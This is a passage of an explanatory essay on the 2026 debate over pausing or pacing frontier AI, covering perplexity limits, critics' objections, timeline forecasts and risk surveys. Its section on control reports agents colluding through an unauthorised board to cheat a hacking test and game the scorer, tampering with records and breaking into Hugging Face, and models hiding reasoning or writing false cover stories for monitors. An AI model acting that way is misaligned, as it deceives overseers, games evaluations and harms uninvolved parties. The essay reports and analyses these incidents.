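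Such a limit works like a pause for whichever lab reaches it first. If lab A is at the limit and lab B is six months behind, A has to stop until it can demonstrate its safeguards, but B can keep training until it reaches the limit too. Under Trazzi's demand, both would stop on the same day and A would keep its lead. OpenAI's version is therefore more demanding for the leader, although a leader with good safeguards could pass the limit without stopping.

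#### Perplexity as the yardstick

To apply a limit, labs need a common measure of how capable a model is. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, in a proposal that Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

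perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in seven, its perplexity falls to 7. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order. Because lower values mean better prediction, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity or loss for every lab's models.

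Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who thought perplexity much better for this purpose than computing power. Labs keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so models could still improve under a limit on computation. A limit on perplexity would restrict those improvements too.

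#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs measure it after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text, and before a second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Second, labs could easily game it. Third, a limit on loss would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't restrict.

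Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He tracked the scores of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier would normally gain 10 points a year, models under the cap could still gain about 5.

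The cap could therefore cut the pace by about half at most. The real effect would probably be smaller because, as Kaplan expects, labs would move researchers and computing power to work the cap didn't cover. Ivanov is also unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' closed models. A 50% reduction would still be a large change for an industry whose leaders say they need more time, but it would not pause development.

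The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or include a penalty for labs that break the rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Kaplan's reply shows that two companies can disagree about what to measure even when both their leaders want to slow down.

### The statements measured against the March demand

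In the table, a statement partly meets the March demand if the speaker accepted that a company should stop when the others do but made no firm promise. Requests for better tools or slower progress do not count.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they said or did | Meets the March demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | Was open to a conditional pause, by the organisers' account | In part |
| January | Amodei | Would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two racing | No |
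| February | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause | No |
| 4 June | Anthropic | Called for a global way to coordinate a pause | No |
| 8 June | Altman and Pachocki | Called for an international body that could slow development | No |
| By July | Anthropic | Expected to slow or temporarily pause if others verifiably did | In part |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | Asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing | No |
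| September | Altman | Discussed a possible joint pause with his staff | In part |
| September | Amodei | Proposed slower progress; committed only to outside evaluators | No |
| November | Amodei | Called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" | No |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | Proposed shared limits that labs could pass only with adequate safeguards | In part |
| 4 December | Kaplan | Shared Anthropic's loss figures and criticised loss as a limit | No |

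No company's statement fully meets the protesters' demand, and the companies have not moved steadily towards it. Anthropic came closest when it said it expected to pause if others did, but in November its chief executive called pausing both undesirable and infeasible. Both positions can hold if Anthropic would reluctantly join a pause that it would never propose. Protesters could fairly ask which position Anthropic would follow if OpenAI and Google offered to stop.

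OpenAI moved the other way, with its leaders asking for an international body in June and, by the end of November, proposing limits at which OpenAI itself would have to stop. If they named the first limit and promised to respect it once the other labs had agreed, that would amount to most of a conditional pause.

### Whether the companies could simply stop

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, and other critics say that companies worried about their own technology could simply stop building it. During his hunger strike, Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic do so. On this view, executives who ask the government to slow them down could slow down without its help.

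OpenAI's halts show that the critics are right about short stops, because it suspended training without a treaty, a law or a promise from anyone else. Altman and Brockman say that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but the company survived it. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, so its customers were still getting new models around the time it was interrupting work on later ones.

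A long stop, however, would lose a company its lead. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for about four months before the rival catches up, or about two if AI doubles the speed of the rival's research. A company that stops alone therefore loses its lead sooner as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when Amodei and Altman most want to slow down.

The critics' argument is stronger for testing the companies' sincerity than for making AI safe, because if Anthropic closed its laboratories, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would still have theirs. But an executive who gives this reason for not stopping should find it easy to promise to stop when the others do, which is the protesters' main reply to the companies. Some employees are close to accepting that reply. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wrote that he used to wish it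 were easier to find big improvements in training and now "kind of" wishes it were harder. He also mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

None of the companies is known to have replied directly to the marches. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not responded to the hunger strikes either, according to Morgan. When Amodei explained in September why he now wanted to slow down, he gave two reasons, the speed of automated research and the attack on Hugging Face.

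## The case against slowing AI down

Two days after Dario Amodei published his September plan for pacing AI, President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown, but libertarian writers, investors and people who want superintelligence soon have made more detailed arguments. They argue that slowing down would lead to more deaths, make AI less safe, help China or protect the largest companies. Some of them want the leading companies to keep their market power so that they can be careful, while others think that power is the main danger.

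### Lost benefits

If stronger AI would cure diseases, a pause would delay those cures, and some people would die waiting. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known evidence that AI can speed up science, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold is a specialised program, and a pause on general-purpose frontier models wouldn't stop anyone from building another like it.

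Supporters of a pause also point out that people could keep using the models they have. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) makes this clear, and Trazzi said the same before the July march. A hospital that reads scans with AI today could go on doing so. The loss from a pause is therefore the difference between what the next models would have done and what researchers can still do with existing ones. That loss is smaller still where something else holds up the work, such as a clinical trial that takes years.

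That difference could still be large. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed by a year some treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths, it would lead to 600,000 more deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so if the pause also lowered the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 820,000 lives on average.

A pause is harder to justify for someone who expects more from AI. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, and a pause would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points for each year it lasted. If the risk is 10%, roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate, that is about a fourteenth of it. These calculations leave out future generations, which favours opponents of a pause, because extinction, unlike a pause, would be permanent.

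In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) doubts that a pause would end. wolajacy argues that AI advances because computer chips steadily improve and investors keep spending more, and cites a chart in which AI's apparently exponential progress disappears after adjusting for investment. On this view, a pause would frighten investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of chips and causing an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction and writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", presumably because everyone alive today would eventually die of other causes.

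Katja Grace, who wrote an essay on pausing that Trazzi endorsed, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who worry about a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also thinks regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little.

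Her reply addresses whether people would want to restart, not whether they could raise the money. The evidence on funding is mixed. Shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because of the prospect of a slower build-out, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). This shows that investors react to talk of slowing down, but the drop was far less severe than an AI winter. AI companies would also have paying customers during a pause, which would give investors a reason to stay. The argument is most convincing against a pause with no agreed end, such as Stop AI's permanent ban.

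### Learning by building

Many opponents say that people learn how to make a technology safe by building and using it. The Improve the News Foundation, which publishes short summaries of opposing views, presents the argument that pausing research makes AI more dangerous because "defenses against misuse need hands-on experience", and that it is backwards to regulate something nobody has built.

In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public without an understanding of what AI can do or the technology to defend against its harmful uses. For instance, if criminals use AI to find holes in software, the people defending that software need comparable AI to find the holes first.

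The attack on Hugging Face in July is probably the best evidence for learning by building. OpenAI's agents behaved in ways that people could not have studied in the much weaker models of 2023. For much the same reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been premature. But the attack also shows this method's risk to others, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

The marchers can answer that a pause would leave today's models available to study, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei now wants more time for safety research on current models, a large concession since he thinks such research needs capable models. Opponents of a pause could still say, correctly, that the next generation will fail in ways this one doesn't. But that is true of every generation, so a company can't use it to decide when it has learned enough from one to start on the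 next.

It can make sense to regulate a technology early. Governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had widely used them, and PauseAI cites that ban as a precedent.

#### Careful companies need a lead

The economics writer Nicholas Decker also thinks a pause would make AI less safe, but for a different reason. He thinks the most likely catastrophe is an AI that behaves like a cancer and evades other AIs' monitoring long enough to cause a disaster, perhaps with biological weapons. Companies can reduce that danger by monitoring more closely during training or by waiting when something looks risky. Because both take money or time, Decker argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a company can do them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

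Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. The AI firm Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company's.

Decker's argument is strong against one company stopping alone, but much weaker against Trazzi's demand, under which the leader's closest competitors would stop on the same day. Those competitors could not catch up, and the leader could spend the pause on the monitoring that Decker recommends.

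Some supporters of slowing AI down defend even a pause by a single company. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier lab stop its capabilities research and move the staff to safety and products. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams and resume training if no one else paused. It would keep learning from the products its customers use. It would lose some of its lead, but could limit the loss by choosing how long to wait.

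Irving also identifies a weakness in the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race asked for in March. A company that has promised to pause if its rivals do must judge whether they have paused or will. The evidence will be ambiguous, and companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence. Stopping for a fixed period would be simpler, though the company would lose more if nobody joined.

### The lead over China

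The Trump administration's main objection is that slowing down would give China the lead. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Trump about Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, he said he wanted to keep America ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". He added that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. He accepted that AI might need some guardrails but did not say which, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

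Amodei had dinner with President Trump two weeks later and apparently did not persuade him. Kitson (2026) reports in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* that Trump still opposed any slowdown, arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause for the same reason earlier that month.

The objection assumes that the United States is ahead, that its lead is very valuable, and that China would keep going if America slowed down. The economist Christian Catalini argued for the last assumption by asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him and points out that the July statement partly concedes his point by saying that nobody will slow down alone. Trump offered more direct evidence when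 he claimed that Xi Jinping had recently promised not to hold AI back, but *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) notes that Trump didn't say where Xi had made this promise.

The organisers reply that they are asking both countries to stop. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, satirises how often opponents miss this. The supporter of a pause suggests that the United States and China prepare for one together. They would agree in advance on a red line, a development that would start the pause, and on green lines, the methods of control they would need before ending it. The opponent ignores this and complains that China will race ahead during a "unilateral" pause.

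The joke is fair to many critics, but a stronger objection is that America might not be able to verify that China had stopped. China could then carry on in secret, and America might be pausing alone without realising it.

Trump wrote that the United States is leading every other country "by a lot", which also weakens his argument. If so, a mutual pause that both sides kept would preserve that lead, and China would have more reason than America to refuse. A large lead would also make a short American pause less dangerous, so the China objection to a brief pause is strongest if the two countries are close.

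### Trump's climate comparison

On Monday 14 September, Trump posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social, his social network. *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026) reproduces one post, in which he grouped people who say that "AI is going to destroy the World" with opponents of data centres. He wrote that they were "the same people" who had recently said that climate change would extinguish the world. In another post, he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and promised that robots would not march into American cities.

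Trump was claiming that people who raised one false alarm are now raising another. Even if one accepts his view of climate change, this is weak evidence about AI, because people who were wrong about the climate could still be right about AI. The claim also misdescribes the people warning about AI. Trump was responding to Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run AI companies and know the technology from inside. Global warming is not a hoax, either. The planet has warmed much as climate scientists predicted, and few of them predicted the end of the world.

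Trump's description of his AI policy is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is nothing to fear. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and ABC News reports that he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. His government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. If a president needs to stop AI companies from doing bad things, at least some of their critics' concerns are valid, and the disagreement is about who should decide when to stop them.

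Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, attributes Trump's attitude partly to his seeing the data centres, the rising stock market and the race with China as his own achievements, and the warnings about AI as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed his view that the alarm has gone too far, as did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on.

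### Rules that favour the largest companies

Other critics suspect that the big AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their rivals more. A safety rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose every developer had to pay $10 million for outside tests of a new model. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.1% of its sales on the tests, while a company with $20 million would spend half.

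Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. A law that required developers to do either would in effect ban open-weight models.

The critics' best evidence is which companies are asking for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement. The Next Web reports that Amodei has suggested an agency like the US aviation regulator, with the power to test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, and that Demis Hassabis wants a body to review models before launch. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs on the day of the statement and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had just supported a letter in favour of open weights. Nvidia gains when more companies build models, so both sides have commercial motives. The Next Web says the motive that critics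 attribute to the big labs is unproven.

Trump's criticism of AI executives contradicts the argument that regulation would secure OpenAI's monopoly. He implied that the same rules would ruin their companies, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Leading the Future, a network of political funds that opposes AI regulation, argues that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The Brockmans' donation complicates the argument about incumbents, because by that argument regulation would enrich OpenAI.

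The marchers answer that they want the largest companies to stop, not to receive a licence to continue. Whether a pause would protect incumbents depends on whom it covers. If only the major labs stopped, smaller companies could catch up with them. If everyone had to stop, OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead for as long as the pause lasted, even if a start-up had a better idea. The critics would then be right about the effect, whatever the protesters intend. Open models that people have already downloaded would remain available either way.

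Petti's larger fear, in *Reason*, is that a ban would need "tyrannical" enforcement and leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. The main example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by people who worry about AI risk. In the happier one, the American government puts the AI labs under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. This is a story about how events might go, and the San Francisco protesters have not marched for it. But Petti is right that somebody would have to look for secret research. A promise among a few companies would require much less surveillance than Stop AI's proposed ban, which would cover even small models.

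### Who is behind the protests

Some critics attack the movement instead of its argument, saying that wealthy donors manufactured the alarm about AI and that the protests are not really grassroots. By November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made this claim about public distrust of AI in general (Fortune, 2025). Basu writes that by September 2026 Sacks was describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to election season.

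A simpler explanation for the timing is that the warnings spread after the attack on Hugging Face in July and the resignation on 8 September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who said he feared AI could destroy humanity. Stop the AI Race had already marched in March and July.

#### T-shirts and small crowds

The evidence that the marches themselves weren't grassroots is slight. Eastman thought the "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" at the September protest suggested that the movement wasn't grassroots. But a few dozen printed T-shirts cost a few hundred dollars, and a group with one demand will naturally repeat it.

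She also quotes the New York Post, which contrasted the few dozen marchers with the more than 40,000 people at the nearby Dreamforce conference. The small turnout is a reasonable argument against calling the march a mass uprising, but it also counts against the idea that a rich organiser was secretly behind it, since such a person could surely have arranged a bigger crowd.

#### The donors

The critics have much better evidence that rich donors support AI safety work in general. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. According to Fortune, she traces more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.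 FTX collapsed in 2022, so Bankman-Fried is very unlikely to have paid for marches in 2026.

A report by the Bull Moose Project gives a bigger figure. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the New York Post says "doomers have been spending a fortune" and that a network around Coefficient Giving, which distributes Moskovitz's money, has spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy calls this account deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds work unrelated to AI, such as global health. The Post puts spending on candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the total.

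None of these totals includes an identified payment to Stop the AI Race, whose funders are unknown. The closest link is through PauseAI, whose members march with Trazzi. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which the Post names among the organisations that received money. Some of the donors' money has therefore probably helped the wider movement, but this doesn't show that anyone paid people to attend or told them what to think. PauseAI says it has built its movement "on very little money".

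Other accusations have even less to do with the marches. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the people who once advised social media companies on disinformation. Its evidence is mostly the past jobs and opinions of people at organisations such as METR, which evaluates models for Anthropic. X said in August that it had found a large network of Chinese bots posting against data centres, though Gizmodo (2026) points out that X's own future depends on data centres. Even if X was right, bots can't account for the people who protested outside OpenAI.

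#### The counter-charge

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from September's backlash, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-funded political groups.

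Johnston concedes that AI safety groups are well funded too and deserve scepticism. He also found critics with no known ties to the industry. His method can show that connected people said similar things in the same week, but they were all reacting to the same news and could have done so without coordinating. Sacks's "psyop" claim has the same weakness.

Both sides spend heavily on elections. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums, spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. Groups that want more safety or public control spent $44.4 million of this, and groups close to the industry spent $27.9 million. The industry side had more money at first. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the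 last quarter before the election. This comparison is possible because super PACs have to disclose their donors. Stop the AI Race could answer much of the charge against it by publishing its own list of donors.

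## How near and how grave the danger is

Trazzi fears AI that improves itself and kills everyone, and Trump calls such fears a hoax. Many views fall between these. People disagree about how soon AI could replace AI researchers, whether companies can keep such systems under control, and how bad a failure would be. Someone can expect AI to automate this research next year and still doubt that it will kill anyone.

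### How soon AI could replace AI researchers

Much of the argument about timing relies on a study of one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team from the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research there. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it.

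The doubling is a rough estimate. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

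Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

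#### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR published its study, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenarios, sharply shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. All the forecasters now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before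 2029.

They start from METR's numbers. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the change, AI alone multiplies that pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), enough to fit a year of progress into seven months. They then project forward in six ways.

| What the method projects | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
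| How much faster employees say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much extra research speed each gain in AI's general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson in which AI improves itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027, or later if it must also match a slower pace in May |

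Most of these methods draw on Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If those are wrong, the forecasts that rely on them will be wrong too. The forecasters published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

Their forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their timelines then proved too slow, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little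 further change and slightly more confidence. Even their most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

#### The case for a later date

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but began to doubt them within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out training as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In one model, if this supply grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

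Tadepalli also distrusts what employees say about their own speed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. If the true figure were even seven, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI, and Tadepalli doubts the staff would agree with that. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3 times for people and about 1.1 times for overall progress.

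Multiplying the two effects gives roughly 1.4, which matches METR's estimate when it included other labs' models. On that reading, Anthropic's progress has sped up, but AI accounts for only a modest part of the speedup. If progress has actually doubled, however, a factor of about 1.4 remains unexplained. OpenAI's researchers also compared new models with an older one rather than with no AI, so their answers understate AI's total effect. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is probably somewhat larger than the survey suggests.

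A separate objection is that METR studied only AI research. An AI that is very good at designing other AIs might still need data from laboratories, factories or offices that is slow and expensive to collect before it could outperform experts there. Tadepalli finds this plausible but doesn't claim to have settled it. The METR study can't settle it either, so it provides much better evidence for automated research than for superintelligence.

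Tadepalli gives no alternative date, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause. Even Patel's later date would leave only a few years to arrange one.

### Whether companies can control what they build

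On 8 July 2026, an OpenAI agent decided that it had no legitimate way to complete a test of its hacking ability, and set up an unauthorised message board. Other agents, which were supposed to be working separately, began to use it to help each other cheat. About 1,200 agents took part in the week to 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside account. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. METR took no payment from OpenAI.

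The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said its agents wanted to steal the test answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, says the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was instead to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Some tried to tamper with records of their actions, though the investigators found no successful changes to the original transcripts. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

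OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. During a test, they worked together when they were supposed to be apart, and they harmed an unrelated company by breaking into its systems. But threatening humanity would take much more. Agents would have to keep going while people who knew about them tried to shut them down, and they would need a way to kill or overpower billions of people. The investigation found no evidence that these agents could do either.

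Safety researchers have long predicted "instrumental convergence", the tendency of advanced AI systems to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The events of July fit this only partly. Some agents sought login credentials and shared infrastructure for the sake of a test score, as the theory predicts, but some ended their own runs, which is contrary to self-preservation.

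#### The sceptics' reading

A sceptic can describe the same events as a badly run test. OpenAI told agents to hack, failed to contain them, and scored them in a way that encouraged cheating. The remedy would then be better containment and scoring rather than a halt to training new models. One internal model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so the fault may lie in how OpenAI trained that model.

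This reading is less convincing because the break-in was not a one-off. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Anthropic has reported agents escaping their closed environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Ordinary precautions might still have stopped the July attack. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of its safeguards, so their findings do not rule this out.

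#### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

In November, concern shifted from what agents had done to unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

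Sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. METR's investigators worked out why agents had joined the July attack by reading the agents' reasoning. That method would be much less reliable in a future incident if the models involved disguised their reasoning.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the employees are worried.

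The report doesn't show how common the worry is, and alarmed employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Disguised advertising seems an unlikely explanation, even though "too powerful to release" is a flattering description of a product. The timing, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, doesn't fit that explanation, and neither does the employees' fear that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

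The most reassuring outside judgement comes from METR, which agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The judgement does not cover models that Anthropic finished later, including any that its employees were worrying about in November.

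### How bad a failure could be

Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from past cases, so the published figures are judgements. The best known come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

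The wording covers more than extinction. A respondent who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 4% chance of permanently taking power from humanity would answer 5%. The question also has no deadline, so a high answer doesn't mean the respondent expects a disaster soon.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way encourages alarming answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question produced similar results, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. It adds that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so pessimists can't have skewed the results by staying while others dropped out. But all four versions raised the subject of extinction or something like it, and the drop-out rate leaves out the large majority of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers, who never started the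 survey.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, without suggesting extinction as an answer. Only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about something nearer and more likely, such as misinformation. Together they suggest that many AI researchers take extinction seriously when asked about it, but few are preoccupied with it.

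| Who answered | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| More than 4,000 AI researchers (published 2026) | Their main worry about AI, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| AI experts (published 2025) | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
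| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk (published 2026) | A slightly altered version of the 2023 question | Mean 50.5%, median between 40% and 60% |

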